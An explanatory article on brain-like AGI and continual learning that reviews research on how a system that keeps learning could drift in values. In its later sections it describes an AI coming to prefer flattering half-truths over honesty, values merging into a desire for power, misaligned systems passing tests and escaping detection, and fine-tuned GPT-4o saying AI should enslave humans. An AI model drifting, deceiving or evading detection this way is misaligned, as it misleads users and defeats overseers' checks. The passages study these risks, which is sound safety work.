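# Brain-like AGI that never stops learning: value change, upbringing, testing and oversight

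## What a brain-like AGI is and why its training never ends

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that could do all the intellectual work that people do, alone or in groups. A brain-like AGI would do this using the same broad kind of learning algorithm as the human brain. Nobody has built one, but AI safety researchers study the idea in advance because such a system would, like a person, keep learning for as long as it ran, and its experience could change what it wanted as well as what it knew. Today, a developer usually trains a model, stops the training, tests the result and releases it. After release, the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that store what a neural network has learned, no longer change. This safety routine would not work well for a brain-like AGI, because there would be no finished version to test.

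Much of the theory comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, who first published a series of posts on it in 2022 and has revised the series several times since. The opening post, *What's the problem & Why work on it now?* (2024), defines brain-like AGI by its "big-picture similarity to key ingredients of human intelligence". The similarity is in the algorithm, so engineers could leave out much of the brain. People can live independently and hold down a job without a cerebellum, for instance, and Byrnes sees no need to give an AGI a sense of smell.

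### The learning subsystem and the steering subsystem

Byrnes (2026), in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, sorts the parts of the brain by whether they learn from scratch, meaning that they start out useless and become useful only through learning within a lifetime. A neural network with random initial weights learns from scratch, and so does a blank flash drive, which holds no information until someone writes to it. Byrnes hypothesizes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, including the cortex and striatum (about 80%) and the cerebellum (about 10%). He calls these parts the learning subsystem. In his hypothesis, the rest, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, does useful work from birth because the genome specifies what it does. He calls this the steering subsystem.

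The genome supplies the learning subsystem's learning rules, its large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each region learns, so the subsystem is not a blank slate. Learning from scratch also doesn't always mean learning from the outside world. Byrnes imagines a bird with an inborn ability to recognize a good song but not to sing one. It would learn to sing by trial and error, and the result would still look like instinct. The steering subsystem has some plasticity, meaning that experience can change it. For example, one circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes the animal more aggressive the more fights it wins. But a circuit like that needs only something close to a counter, which is much simpler than learning a whole model of the world.

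Some of the steering subsystem's work involves no learning. It raises goosebumps in the cold, and it makes a mouse run when a dark shape expands overhead. Byrnes (2026) explains in *Two subsystems* that the detector for that shape cannot sit in the visual cortex, because the cortex finds its own patterns in visual input and the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will come to represent a swooping bird. The steering subsystem therefore needs its own, cruder sensory processing.

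The steering subsystem gets its name from its other main task, which is to send rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem. These signals determine what the learning is for. In Byrnes's simplified illustration, a squirrel and a person have roughly similar learning algorithms in the cortex, but the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the person's rewards high social status. In an AGI, programmers would write most of the steering subsystem. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* describes a slot in the source code for the reward function, where they can put whatever they want. They don't have to include anything resembling human compassion, and Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows what code would produce it.

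This two-subsystem picture is a contested hypothesis. Byrnes counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly as a likely supporter. He expects strong disagreement from evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that the cortex comes with specialised inborn modules, and from researchers who compare the newborn cortex to a network that evolution has already trained. He suspects that most neuroscientists have never considered the question in this form. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* praises his synthesis, though its writer had been thinking along similar lines since 2016. The later argument about training and deployment depends little on where the boundary between the two subsystems lies, because it relies only on the fact that brains keep learning throughout life.

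### How a thought becomes a want

Byrnes thinks the brain uses a form of model-based reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is learning from reward, and a model-based system also uses predictions when it chooses what to do.

The predictions come from the world model, a learned store of concepts and expectations about how things are and what will happen. It grows mostly by correcting its own errors. Someone who is surprised to see a ball bounce, for example, will expect it the next time. The reward function is the fixed rule by which the steering subsystem scores what is happening, for example that pain is bad and that eating when hungry is good. This rule gives little guidance about a plan for next week, because none of it has happened yet. The value function provides that guidance through a learned estimate of how much reward a thought, plan or situation will bring. In a chess program,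 the code that checks for a win is part of the reward function, while the value function estimates how promising a position is, based on what the program has learned.

Byrnes's running example is a slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake that a person tried once, two years ago, and loved. The thought "I could order one for my birthday" arises in the cortex, which is possible only because the world model already contains the cake, birthdays and bakeries. The value function then estimates the thought's value, and other learned predictors make more specific forecasts, such as whether a sweet taste is coming. These forecasts translate the thought for the steering subsystem, whose inborn circuits have no concept of a bakery but can use a signal that means "sweet taste likely".

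The steering subsystem usually uses the value function's estimate as the thought's final score, but it can override that estimate. If the person feels sick at that moment, the forecast of eating counts against the thought, and ordering the cake feels unpleasant even though it would not arrive for a week. A thought that scores well persists and can lead to actions and further thoughts, such as finding the bakery's number. Otherwise, the thought fades and the cortex produces another.

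The brain learns by comparing its predictions with what happens next. When the person first bit into the cake, the learned predictors had forecast something mildly pleasant, but the inborn taste circuits reacted far more strongly. The steering subsystem sent back a correction, and from then on any thought of eating prinsesstårta scored higher. The person had learned from experience to want prinsesstårta, a concept that appears nowhere in the genome.

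A system's values, in the sense of what it wants, therefore depend on the value function and the concepts it assigns value to. Both are learned, and both keep changing. This makes it hard for a programmer to get an AGI to want, say, a cure for Alzheimer's disease. The concept is somewhere in a huge, unlabelled store that no human wrote, and early in the system's life it doesn't exist yet. The programmer can write the reward function directly but can influence the values only through the system's learning.

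### A lifetime as one training run

Developers train a language model by adjusting its weights on large quantities of text and then on more selective material, and at some point they stop. Evaluators then test the model, and the company deploys copies of it to many users at once. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov et al., 2026) describes the assumption behind this process, which is that the same input gives the same spread of outputs for every user, today or in six months, until a developer or user deliberately changes something.

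Brains have no such stages. Byrnes equates an animal's whole lifetime with a single training run. He considers continual learning (lasting changes to a system from its own experience while it is in use) so central that he would not call any system without it a brain-like AGI. He points out that a person who lost it would have complete anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories.

He illustrates the contrast with two economic beliefs that seem to conflict. One is the textbook rule that demand curves usually slope down, which suggests that a higher minimum wage will reduce employment. The other is that many studies find no such effect on unemployment. Suppose an AI encounters both, works out a subtler view that accommodates them, and builds on that view afterwards. If a language model does this during training, its weights change. If it does this while answering a user, its weights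 stay the same, and the new understanding exists only in the activations, the temporary values that the network computes as it processes the text. Two different algorithms therefore handle what looks from the outside like the same intellectual step. A brain-like AGI would use one algorithm in both cases, with the same lasting result, so the system would work the same way in "training" and "deployment".

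Byrnes considers this a large point in favour of continual learning as a route to AGI, because its designers have to solve the problem only once. Saving engineering effort makes the design plausible, but it doesn't show that two separate mechanisms could never do as well, and researchers disagree about whether they could.

Early and late learning would still differ in cost. Raising a system from nothing to adult competence would be expensive, but a developer could cheaply copy the competent adult and let each copy learn its own job. So there would still be a day when the system left the childhood environment its developers had chosen for its early learning and started work. Its algorithm would keep running unchanged. Developers could save a snapshot, a copy of the system at that moment, and test it as thoroughly as they liked, but the working system would meanwhile read new books and have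 new ideas. Byrnes asks whether an AGI that is now trying in good faith to be ethical and helpful will still be trying six months later, and he regards the question as open. The worry is value drift, which is change in a system's values over time that its designers did not choose.

### Four levels of learning after release

Today's AI products already change during use, though less than a brain does. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish systems by what adapts. They give each system an internal state *z*, which can include earlier messages, stored notes and the weights themselves. After turn *t* of session *s*, the system draws its answer to an input *x* from a probability distribution *p*(· | *z*ₛ,ₜ, *x*). In a frozen system, the state always equals its starting value *z*₀,₀, so the distribution depends only on the input. In every other system, the same question can get a different answer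 next week because of what happened in between.

| Level | What changes | How long the change lasts | Where it occurs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen | Nothing | No carry-over between queries | A model that answers isolated queries |
| In-context | The text in the context window, the material the model can take in at once | Until the session ends | ChatGPT and other chat applications, AI agents |
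| Storage-based | An external store that the system writes to and reads from | Across sessions | Chatbot memory, agents that edit their own files |
| Parameter-based | The weights, or the structure of the agent | Across sessions | Research systems, as of May 2026 |

A system can learn at more than one level. A chatbot with a memory feature learns both in context and through its memory store, so it is not frozen under this scheme, even though the model inside it has fixed weights. The scheme excludes one-off fine-tuning by a user and a company's release of a new version, because neither is a continuous and autonomous response to experience. Each instance of a learning system also has different users and tasks, so instances that began identical become different. Pacchiardi and colleagues use the term "behavioural trajectory" for the path that a system's abilities and tendencies take as it learns.

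It is less clear how much the products in the middle rows learn. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns that a changed store, or even a better score on one task, does not establish learning. The gain also has to survive delay and interference, be revised when the world changes, and carry over to tasks beyond the remembered episodes. In *Continual Learning Bench* (June 2026), Asawa, Glaze and colleagues tested frontier models on sequences of realistic tasks, with a measure designed to separate what a system had learned along the way from what it could already do. The systems often read too much into their latest observations or failed to reuse what they had found out earlier. Simply keeping the history in the context window worked better than the dedicated memory systems. According to *Prosaic Continual Learning*, written memories can give a model the right information,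 but with this approach the real gains in intelligence come only with the next generation of models.

A brain-like AGI would belong in the bottom row, but something like the second row would apply too, since a brain holds material briefly in mind. It could also keep a diary, as people do. It fits the scheme only approximately, because Pacchiardi and colleagues designed the levels for models with context windows and acknowledge that other kinds of AI may need different ones. The scheme also doesn't specify which parameters change. In a brain-like AGI they would include the value function's parameters, so ordinary experience on the job could change what the system wanted.

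### Does the brain have two stages after all?

Byrnes wrote that if a man introduces himself as Fred, and a minute later his listener calls him Fred, the listener knows the name through continual learning. A reader of his series objected that brains separate short-term from long-term memory. On a common account, the hippocampus records new events and the memories gradually move to the rest of the cortex, perhaps mostly during sleep. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* similarly describes a hippocampus that stores new memories quickly and a neocortex that updates gradually. The reader also cited the sedative Rohypnol, which blocks the formation of long-term memories but, as far as the reader knew, leaves people able to recall a name they heard a couple of minutes earlier. If memory does work in two stages, the first might resemble a language model's context window, and the second a later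 round of training on what the first had collected.

Byrnes replied that the hippocampus is itself part of the cortex and stores memories in synapses, the connections between neurons, as the rest of the cortex does. He thinks the difference is that the hippocampus changes its synapses after a single event, while most of the cortex needs several repetitions. If so, memories that seem to migrate actually stay in the hippocampus, which recalls an event a few times until the slower regions have learned from it too. He thinks the context window corresponds instead to working memory, the pattern of neurons active at a given moment. The Rohypnol evidence mildly surprised him but did not change his mind, since a synapse might pass through a temporary state that the drug prevents from becoming permanent. He said he was unsure of the biochemistry.

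Other research gives the objection some support. Brown University's *Researchers uncover similarities between human and AI learning* (2025) describes how quick in-context learning interacts with slower, lasting learning in people and neural networks. In both, the harder a task was to get right, the better the learner retained it. The proposed explanation is that errors prompt the brain to update long-term memory, whereas error-free in-context learning makes behaviour more flexible and engages long-term memory less.

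If the reader is right, Byrnes's claim that one process does everything needs qualifying. Developers of a brain-like AGI might then have a useful interval between an experience and its lasting effects, in which they could inspect what the system was about to learn. They still would not have a finished model, because the transfer into long-term memory continues throughout life, and a snapshot taken before one round of transfer would be out of date after the next.

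## Whether general intelligence needs weights that keep changing

If a frozen model could be generally intelligent, developers could keep training, testing and releasing models as they do now, and nobody would have to build an AGI that never stops learning. In March 2026 Byrnes argued that frozen models have a limit that human learners do not. He doesn't think this means that language models are dumb, or that they could never lead to superintelligence.

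### Why a frozen imitator would stop improving

Byrnes's examples of "real" continual learning are the human brain and game-playing programs such as AlphaZero, which began with random weights and became expert by playing against itself. In both, experience permanently changes the weights, and new learning builds on old. He thinks discussions of language models often confuse this with keeping track of information, but no system of notes would let a 15-year-old skip the twenty years of work it takes to become a world expert by 35.

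Byrnes's argument is about imitation learning, in which a model learns to predict what someone else will do next. Language models learn to imitate human text this way in the first and largest stage of their training. Suppose engineers train a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict the moves of a second program while that program learns the video game Breakout from scratch. They then freeze the transformer and let it play. If the original program ran for another ten million moves, it would keep finding better strategies, but Byrnes doesn't think the frozen transformer would.

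To keep up, the copy would have to reproduce in its activations what the original does by changing its weights millions of times. An ideal learner with unlimited computing power could find the original's learning algorithm by searching through every possible program. Training a transformer only finds the best transformer, and Byrnes thinks it very unlikely that one would contain a different large learning algorithm running for millions of steps, though he accepts that a transformer can imitate a few steps. One commenter on his post estimated that a transformer with *D* layers can carry out at most roughly *D* steps of gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights, in a single pass, however long its context window is.

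Critics cited experiments in which transformers trained on the learning histories of other programs seemed to have picked up the ability to learn. Byrnes replied that these experiments don't separate learning how to learn from learning what the teacher program found out. Someone who watches a friend spend an hour working out how to beat a video game opponent, and then wins in five minutes with the same trick, has only learned the trick. He suggested cutting off the recorded history well before the teacher reaches its best play and checking whether the transformer goes on to surpass anything in the recording. The critic who had cited one of these papers as a counterexample conceded that its key graph did not show this. Another commenter reported a toy success, in which a small network trained to imitate 50 rounds of learning in a simple gambling problem was still learning at round 100.

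### The linear algebra thought experiment

Byrnes's best-known illustration uses linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices (grids of numbers) and the operations on them. In it, a language model is trained on data that excludes linear algebra and everything that depends on it, then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that the books don't cover, or develop the subject further. Nobody had run the experiment when he wrote this.

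A human student would find the first chapters just as unintelligible as the frozen model does. The model's weights stay the same as it reads, but her brain changes as she works, so after a few weeks she half understands the concepts in a sentence about eigenvectors, and her own notes start to help her.

The number of layers matters because a transformer computes in a fixed order. To produce each token (a word or part of one), it passes information up through its layers once. A lower layer cannot use what a higher layer has worked out, even at an earlier place in the text. Understanding eigenvectors, for example, requires some grasp of matrix multiplication, which requires some grasp of matrices. If all three are new to the model, it has to process each concept in higher layers than the one it builds on, so a subject with a long enough chain of new concepts will require more layers than the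 model has.

### Replies to Byrnes

Models that reason in writing can get around part of this limit. The top layer's result determines the next token, which enters the bottom layer. A model with *L* layers that writes *T* tokens can therefore perform up to about *L* × *T* steps in sequence, instead of *L*. It could work out what a matrix is, write down an explanation and build on it later. But each time, the lower layers receive the top layer's result only as a single token from a fixed vocabulary.

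Byrnes regards the written explanation as equivalent to another textbook page, and textbooks already explain what a matrix is. He believes that no text, including text the model wrote itself, could get a model with no linear algebra in its weights to understand eigenvectors in a single pass.

So the disagreement is about whether such a text could exist. Byrnes's main critic in this exchange thought it plausible for some near-future model. Reinforcement learning, the critic argued, could train a model to write explanations suited to its own lower layers, try several, and look elsewhere when one fails. This might be messy and extremely inefficient, but so was the human invention of linear algebra. The critic also doubted that automating AI research would require learning this deep, because the field's concepts are already well developed. By the end, the critic was a little less confident that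 a suitable text exists, and Byrnes had not changed his mind.

Another option is periodic fine-tuning, in which a model would work from its context window for some months before developers trained the useful results into its weights. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* says that written notes, retrieval and this kind of retraining may be enough, with expense as the main obstacle. It also takes seriously the possibility that something more basic is missing, since brains have no hard boundary between short-term and lasting learning. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, is more optimistic and expects that scaling up existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

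Periodic fine-tuning doesn't contradict Byrnes's argument, because it changes the weights. He separately doubts that a closed group of language models could invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights, though he added that time would tell. If he is wrong about this, developers could reach general intelligence and still have a fixed version to test between rounds of training.

### New theorems from fixed weights

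Byrnes supported his prediction with observations from early 2026 or before. AI companies were spending billions of dollars a year on training data, which fit his view that a model's understanding comes almost entirely from training. Models were more likely to fail in unusual private codebases, which are full of connected details that appear nowhere on the internet. Mathematicians seemed to agree that models had not come up with useful new conceptual frames.

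The observation about mathematics was soon out of date. By late May an internal OpenAI model had solved Paul Erdős's unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) called it one of the central open problems in discrete geometry. In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a deterministic linear-time algorithm for minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points of a network using links with the smallest total weight. Finding such an algorithm had been an open problem for decades. According to Aaronson's November post "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen", the three researchers credited the main ideas entirely to the model GPT-6.2 Astra and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

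Astra is a released model with fixed weights, so a frozen model can have research ideas that specialists had missed for decades. This is evidence against Byrnes's suggestion that language models get confused and fall back on familiar concepts once the work is innovative enough. It is less relevant to linear algebra, because spanning trees have a large literature, which Astra had presumably trained on, and a new algorithm may need only a few new ideas on top of many familiar ones. Aaronson (2026) also posted the abstract of a talk on another proof, apparently machine-written. The speaker considers its main innovation to be a new code construction called "Hadamard with a noise test". That is a new concept by any ordinary standard, but it extends the Hadamard code, a standard tool.

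Byrnes had already said that combining familiar concepts in new ways requires no learning in his sense. He is asking about a subject where nearly every concept is new and each depends on others. Proving more theorems may not settle the question, because a sceptic can describe almost any theorem, including most of those proved by humans, as a recombination of known ideas. The experiment with linear algebra removed would be a fairer test, since it fixes in advance which concepts count as new. The 2026 results also don't show that one frozen model could keep advancing a field for decades, because developers kept training new models as the field advanced.

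A more controlled comparison favours putting what is learned in the model's context over changing its weights, at least for small amounts of learning. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues gave a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, streams of related tasks, such as repairing one software library or correcting queries to one database. They scored the model on each task before it could learn from that task, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks.

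| What adapted | Average success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Weights, through reinforcement learning | 37.0% |
| Context, through records of past attempts | 49.4% |
| Both | 51.6% |

A second method of updating the weights, in which the model learned from a copy of itself that had extra information, did slightly worse than no adaptation. When the model instead learned in context from past attempts, it stopped repeating searches it no longer needed, but it also skipped checks that it did need, and often submitted a database query without trying it out first. Adding reinforcement learning restored many of those checks.

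Success on these tasks depends mostly on familiarity with a particular library or database, which Byrnes would call information. The streams were also short, at 21 to 44 tasks. In the longest, the database stream, updating the weights did about as well as using the context (33.1% against 32.7%). The result therefore supports the view that notes help a lot in ordinary work, but it doesn't help answer the question about new concepts.

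### Methods that change the weights

The main technical obstacle to learning in the weights is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that trains on something new can abruptly lose what it could do before. Researchers disagree about how serious this is for large models. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that forgetting shrinks as models grow, and notes that developers already train language models in several very different stages without ruining them. But Transformer mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more.

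Sparse memory fine-tuning tries to limit the damage by changing very few weights at a time. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced one layer of a model with a pool of a million memory slots, of which each token uses only a handful. For each batch of new text, they scored every slot *i* as

score(*i*) = [*c*(*i*) / Σⱼ *c*(*j*)] × log[(*N* + 1) / (*n*(*i*) + 1)]

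Here *c*(*i*) is the number of times the new batch uses slot *i*, *N* is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, and *n*(*i*) is how many of those batches use the slot. A slot scores highly if the new text uses it often and ordinary text seldom does. Training then changes only the top-scoring slots (500 in the experiment on single facts).

In that experiment, a model with 1.3 billion parameters learned 1,000 trivia facts in sequence. Its score on a separate set of questions fell by 89% when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. It fell by 71% with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest alone, and by 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning. Later work was less striking. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, added memory slots to an existing model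 less than half that size. Its score on medical exam questions rose by 2.5 percentage points, with very little forgetting. LoRA and full fine-tuning produced larger gains but more forgetting. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) also describes adding memory to finished models, and reports fast learning with little forgetting, so the method doesn't require training a model from scratch.

Nested learning, a method from Google Research, makes different parts of a network change at different speeds. The fast parts take in new material, and the slow parts retain what the network has already learned. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a test in which models had to learn two little-documented languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, performance on the first language collapsed after the second was introduced. A version with three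 speeds of memory nearly matched the score of a model that had learned only one language. Learning a language is closer than learning trivia to what Byrnes has in mind, because the parts of a language depend on one another, though the models had already been trained on many other languages. The computer scientist Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that nested learning was not a breakthrough and probably just made the model "forget a little bit less".

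Other methods are designed to be faster. With Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI published in February 2026, a second network reads a document and generates the added weights at once, without fine-tuning. Byrnes called this work cool but did not think it qualified as real continual learning. *Continual Learning in Transition (2026)* describes methods that update parts of a model while it processes a long text, by training it to predict each next token.

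Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, consider recent methods of adapting during use to be minor variations on a rigid design. They write that deployed models learn "essentially nothing", because human engineers choose the data and decide when and how training happens. They propose a System A that learns by observing, a System B that learns by acting, and a System M that controls what the other two attend to and when they learn, explore or replay a memory. System M would stay fixed for the system's whole life, much as a reward function does in Byrnes's picture. Simulated evolution would design System M and set the starting state of the other two, since Dupoux and colleagues hold that no animal begins with a randomly wired network. This would take a lot of computation, because each data point requires simulating a whole lifetime and the process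 might need millions of them.

They think fully autonomous learners of broad scope are probably decades away. They made this forecast in March 2026, before the year's most surprising results in mathematics, but those results are weak evidence against the forecast because they came from models that don't learn in this way.

As of early December 2026, no general-purpose model in public use appears to change its own weights as people use it. The nearest case is Composer, a programming model from the coding-tool company Cursor. Cursor has trained it on data from users' sessions and updated it as often as every five hours. But the company runs the training, every user gets the same weights, and those weights are fixed between updates.

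One reason for the delay is the cost of serving such a model. Companies keep costs down by running many users' requests through the same weights at once, which becomes much harder if each user's copy has learned different things. *In-Cell Learning (2026)* argues that the decisive obstacle is losing certification. A released model has benchmark reports, safety reviews and sometimes an outside body's approval, all of which refer to one exact set of weights and no longer describe the running model once it is updated.

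## How experience changes what a learning system wants

A system that keeps learning can outgrow its safety reviews by coming to want different things. In a brain-like AGI, experience would keep adjusting the value function, which estimates future reward. The simplest rule for this adjustment in reinforcement learning is

*V* ← *V* + α(*r* − *V*)

Here *V* is the value the system currently gives an option, and *r* is the reward it has just received for choosing it. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The arrow means the result on the right replaces the old *V*. The difference *r* − *V* is the surprise. If the reward is exactly what the system expected, the surprise is zero and *V* stays the same.

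Suppose the reward function pays for approval from whomever the AI is talking to. In its childhood environment, teachers approved of honesty, so honesty has a value of 1 and shading the truth has a value of 0. The AI then starts a sales job. Customers shrug at frank answers, which now earn 0, and warm to flattering half-truths, which earn 0.6. With α = 0.1, the values change like this:

| Experiences of each | Value of honesty | Value of shading the truth |
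| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

After *n* experiences of each, honesty is worth 0.9ⁿ and shading the truth is worth 0.6 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), so shading the truth becomes worth more after the tenth experience of each. The reward function's code is the same, and only the people giving the approval have changed.

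The example assumes that the AI tries both options equally often. If it always chose the option it valued more, it would never tell a half-truth, because the value of honesty shrinks towards 0 without reaching it. But a single accidental half-truth would raise the value of half-truths to 0.06, and the value of honesty would fall below that after 27 unrewarded honest answers.

A real value function would also calculate values from shared concepts rather than keep a separate number for each option. What the AI learned about honesty with customers could therefore affect its honesty with its developers.

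### Four routes to different values

Good intentions at the start may not prevent any of this. Byrnes imagines a new president who wants to serve the people and never become corrupt. The president can give an honest accountant the passwords to every bank account and arrange regular meetings with a trustworthy friend. These precautions help against temptations the president foresees, but Byrnes knows of no reliable way for anyone to dictate what their future self will want.

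In the sales example, values change because a new setting rewards different things. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this to another phase of training, with the objective of doing the job well. Developers can choose training material with safety in mind, but nobody chooses a workplace's incentives that way. Similarly, people who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and people in sales or negotiation often get better at manipulating others.

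New concepts can change values without any new reward. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that personal identity consists only of psychological continuity. He then reasoned that no sharp line separates one's future self from other people, so it makes no sense to care greatly about that self and not at all about other people. An AI that cared about conscious beings might similarly come to believe that consciousness, as people ordinarily think of it, doesn't exist. It could keep caring about the ordinary notion, care about something else instead, or decide that nothing matters.

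Reflection can also change an agent's values. *Value systematization*, an essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, describes how an agent can come to see its old values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. In his clearest example, utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and end up caring mainly about maximizing welfare, which covers many of those intuitions and gives answers where they conflict. The preference for simplicity competes with what Ngo calls conservatism, an attachment to the values one already has. Utilitarians favor simplicity more than most people do, and give up intuitions that others keep.

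An AGI might combine values that had caused little trouble separately. Ngo suggests that curiosity, a liking for new tools and a habit of stockpiling resources could merge into a desire for power over the world, but that human morality and cooperation with other AIs could merge into benevolence towards other agents. He considers the result hard to predict or detect. He expects AIs to systematize their values less than people do, because human brains have less capacity and less data than large artificial networks and so need simple rules more. Values can also become narrower. If an AI that wants resources is then trained where money is the only resource, it may end up wanting only money.

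Researchers disagree about whether an AGI would question its highest goals or only its methods. Conflicts between goals could prompt such questions, as when being helpful requires being less than honest. Some developers also encourage reflection. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, for example, expresses the hope that Claude will endorse its values after careful thought. A continual learner could keep whatever conclusions it reached.

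The last route is undirected drift, in which many small changes accumulate and none of them is aimed at the system's values. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, by Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, describes a scenario in which an AI with a growing long-term memory notices that its attitude to democracy has changed and isn't sure why.

The routes can combine. An AI might pick up a bad habit at work, turn it into a general goal through reflection, and pass it to other instances through a shared memory.

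### The sharp left turn

All of this matters more for a system that keeps making discoveries. Some AI safety researchers, including Nate Soares, expect a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields but its good behaviour does not. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes (2025) bases his version of the argument on open-ended learning, which requires generating ideas, selecting the ones that hold up, and building on them. This is how people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons in 100,000 years with essentially the same brains. Each discovery also gave them new options, which took them further from the conditions in which their drives had developed.

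Abilities survive such a change because the system keeps correcting its false beliefs and failed plans against real results, in new fields as well as old ones. Byrnes thinks nothing comparable corrects values. Wanting the wrong thing doesn't make an experiment fail the way a wrong engineering theory makes a bridge fall down.

He illustrates this with a fictional demigod, Ev, who designs human beings 100,000 years ago. She wants them to pass on their genes, so she gives them sensible drives, such as a taste for sugar and an aversion to injury. She tests them in Pleistocene Africa, where they do well, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, birth control, video games, and people taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. Humans still have all the drives she designed, but those drives have led to desires she would have struggled to predict. Byrnes expects AGI programmers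 to be surprised in the same way, even if they design the reward function carefully.

Some critics think Ev should be fairly pleased, because people still enjoy sweet food and sex, most still want children, and humanity has not died out. Byrnes replies that whether she is pleased depends on which goals the storyteller gives her. His point is that she is surprised, and that some surprises could be very unpleasant.

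Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope argue that good values should extend further than abilities, because it is usually easier to know what people want than how to achieve it. Someone with no idea how to make a super-plague can still be firmly against making one. An AI that had absorbed human preferences could therefore apply them to problems nobody has solved. Byrnes accepts that a robust motivation to be helpful would work like this, but he tentatively doubts that the motivation would stay robust while the AI kept revising its own concepts.

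The behaviour of today's models cannot settle the dispute. When Byrnes wrote, he thought public models could not, to any significant degree, select good ideas and keep building on them. The mathematical proofs of 2026 suggest that models have become good at selecting ideas, but the models that produced them had fixed weights. Good behaviour in models with fixed weights is therefore only weak evidence about how a system would behave if it could keep changing its own understanding for years.

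### Is misalignment like entropy?

Here, an AI is aligned if it wants what its developers intended. Clymer and his co-authors state the idea of undirected change precisely in the Alignment Drift Hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, an AI that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications if its developers' tests are fixed and unreliable, even if the developers keep selecting for alignment.

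One argument that continued learning tends to erode alignment uses an analogy from thermodynamics. A warm pot in a cold room is an unusual arrangement of heat, and random molecular motion evens it out. Aligned weights are also an unusual arrangement, so random changes should tend to make them less aligned. A burner can keep the pot warm, but only until the gas runs out. Testing may also work only for a time, because developers remove the misaligned systems they catch and leave the ones that pass, including any misaligned systems the tests miss.

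Clymer and colleagues point out a weakness in their own analogy. To escape correction, a system has to be misaligned and still pass every test, which is also unusual. The hypothesis therefore holds only if there are far more ways to be secretly misaligned than to be aligned, training can move a system between the two without a loss of performance, and long training tends to end in the larger of these two groups. They knew of no tests of these claims.

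The mathematics of random change also counts against the analogy. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, consider a model with *n* weights that takes one small step of length η in a random direction. The expected damage to an aligned behaviour is about

η² × Tr(*F*) / 2*n*

*F*, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the behaviour is to changes in the weights in each direction, and Tr(*F*) is the total sensitivity. When there are billions of weights and only a few sensitive directions, a random step does very little damage. As long as this approximation holds, a hundred independent random steps do only about a hundred times as much damage as one.

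Training steps are not random, however. Springer and colleagues prove that fine-tuning on an unrelated task can start in a harmless direction and then curve towards sensitive ones. Under their conditions, the damage early in training grows at least in proportion to the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies that minimum by 16. These conditions are idealized, and they include the new task's curvature pushing the weights towards the sensitive directions. But if Springer and colleagues are right, drift is real and entropy explains it poorly. Developers might be able to predict drift, since it would depend on the task.

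Clymer and colleagues simulated how fast drift could slip past developers, using 10,000 agents that differed in how readily they drifted and in whether developers could detect it. The developers replaced every misaligned agent they detected, which removed fast drifters early, and alignment then declined only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. But when slow drifters were rare at the start, much more undetectable misalignment built up before the decline levelled off. In a second simulation, each correction also made the misalignment detector slightly less reliable, and alignment eventually collapsed. Alignment held up when fooling the detector also reduced the model's ability.

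They also fine-tuned two language models on neutral instructions and tested how willing the models were to break the law for their own benefit. Llama-3-70B hardly changed. GPT-4o-mini became more misaligned and then less so, which the hypothesis doesn't predict. The researchers guess that the hypothesis either is false or describes a drift too slow to matter.

### What fine-tuning does to language models

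Training a model on a narrow task can change how it answers unrelated questions. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. They then asked it unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a chosen set of these questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model never gave misaligned answers to these questions. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate after fine-tuning was about 50%. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

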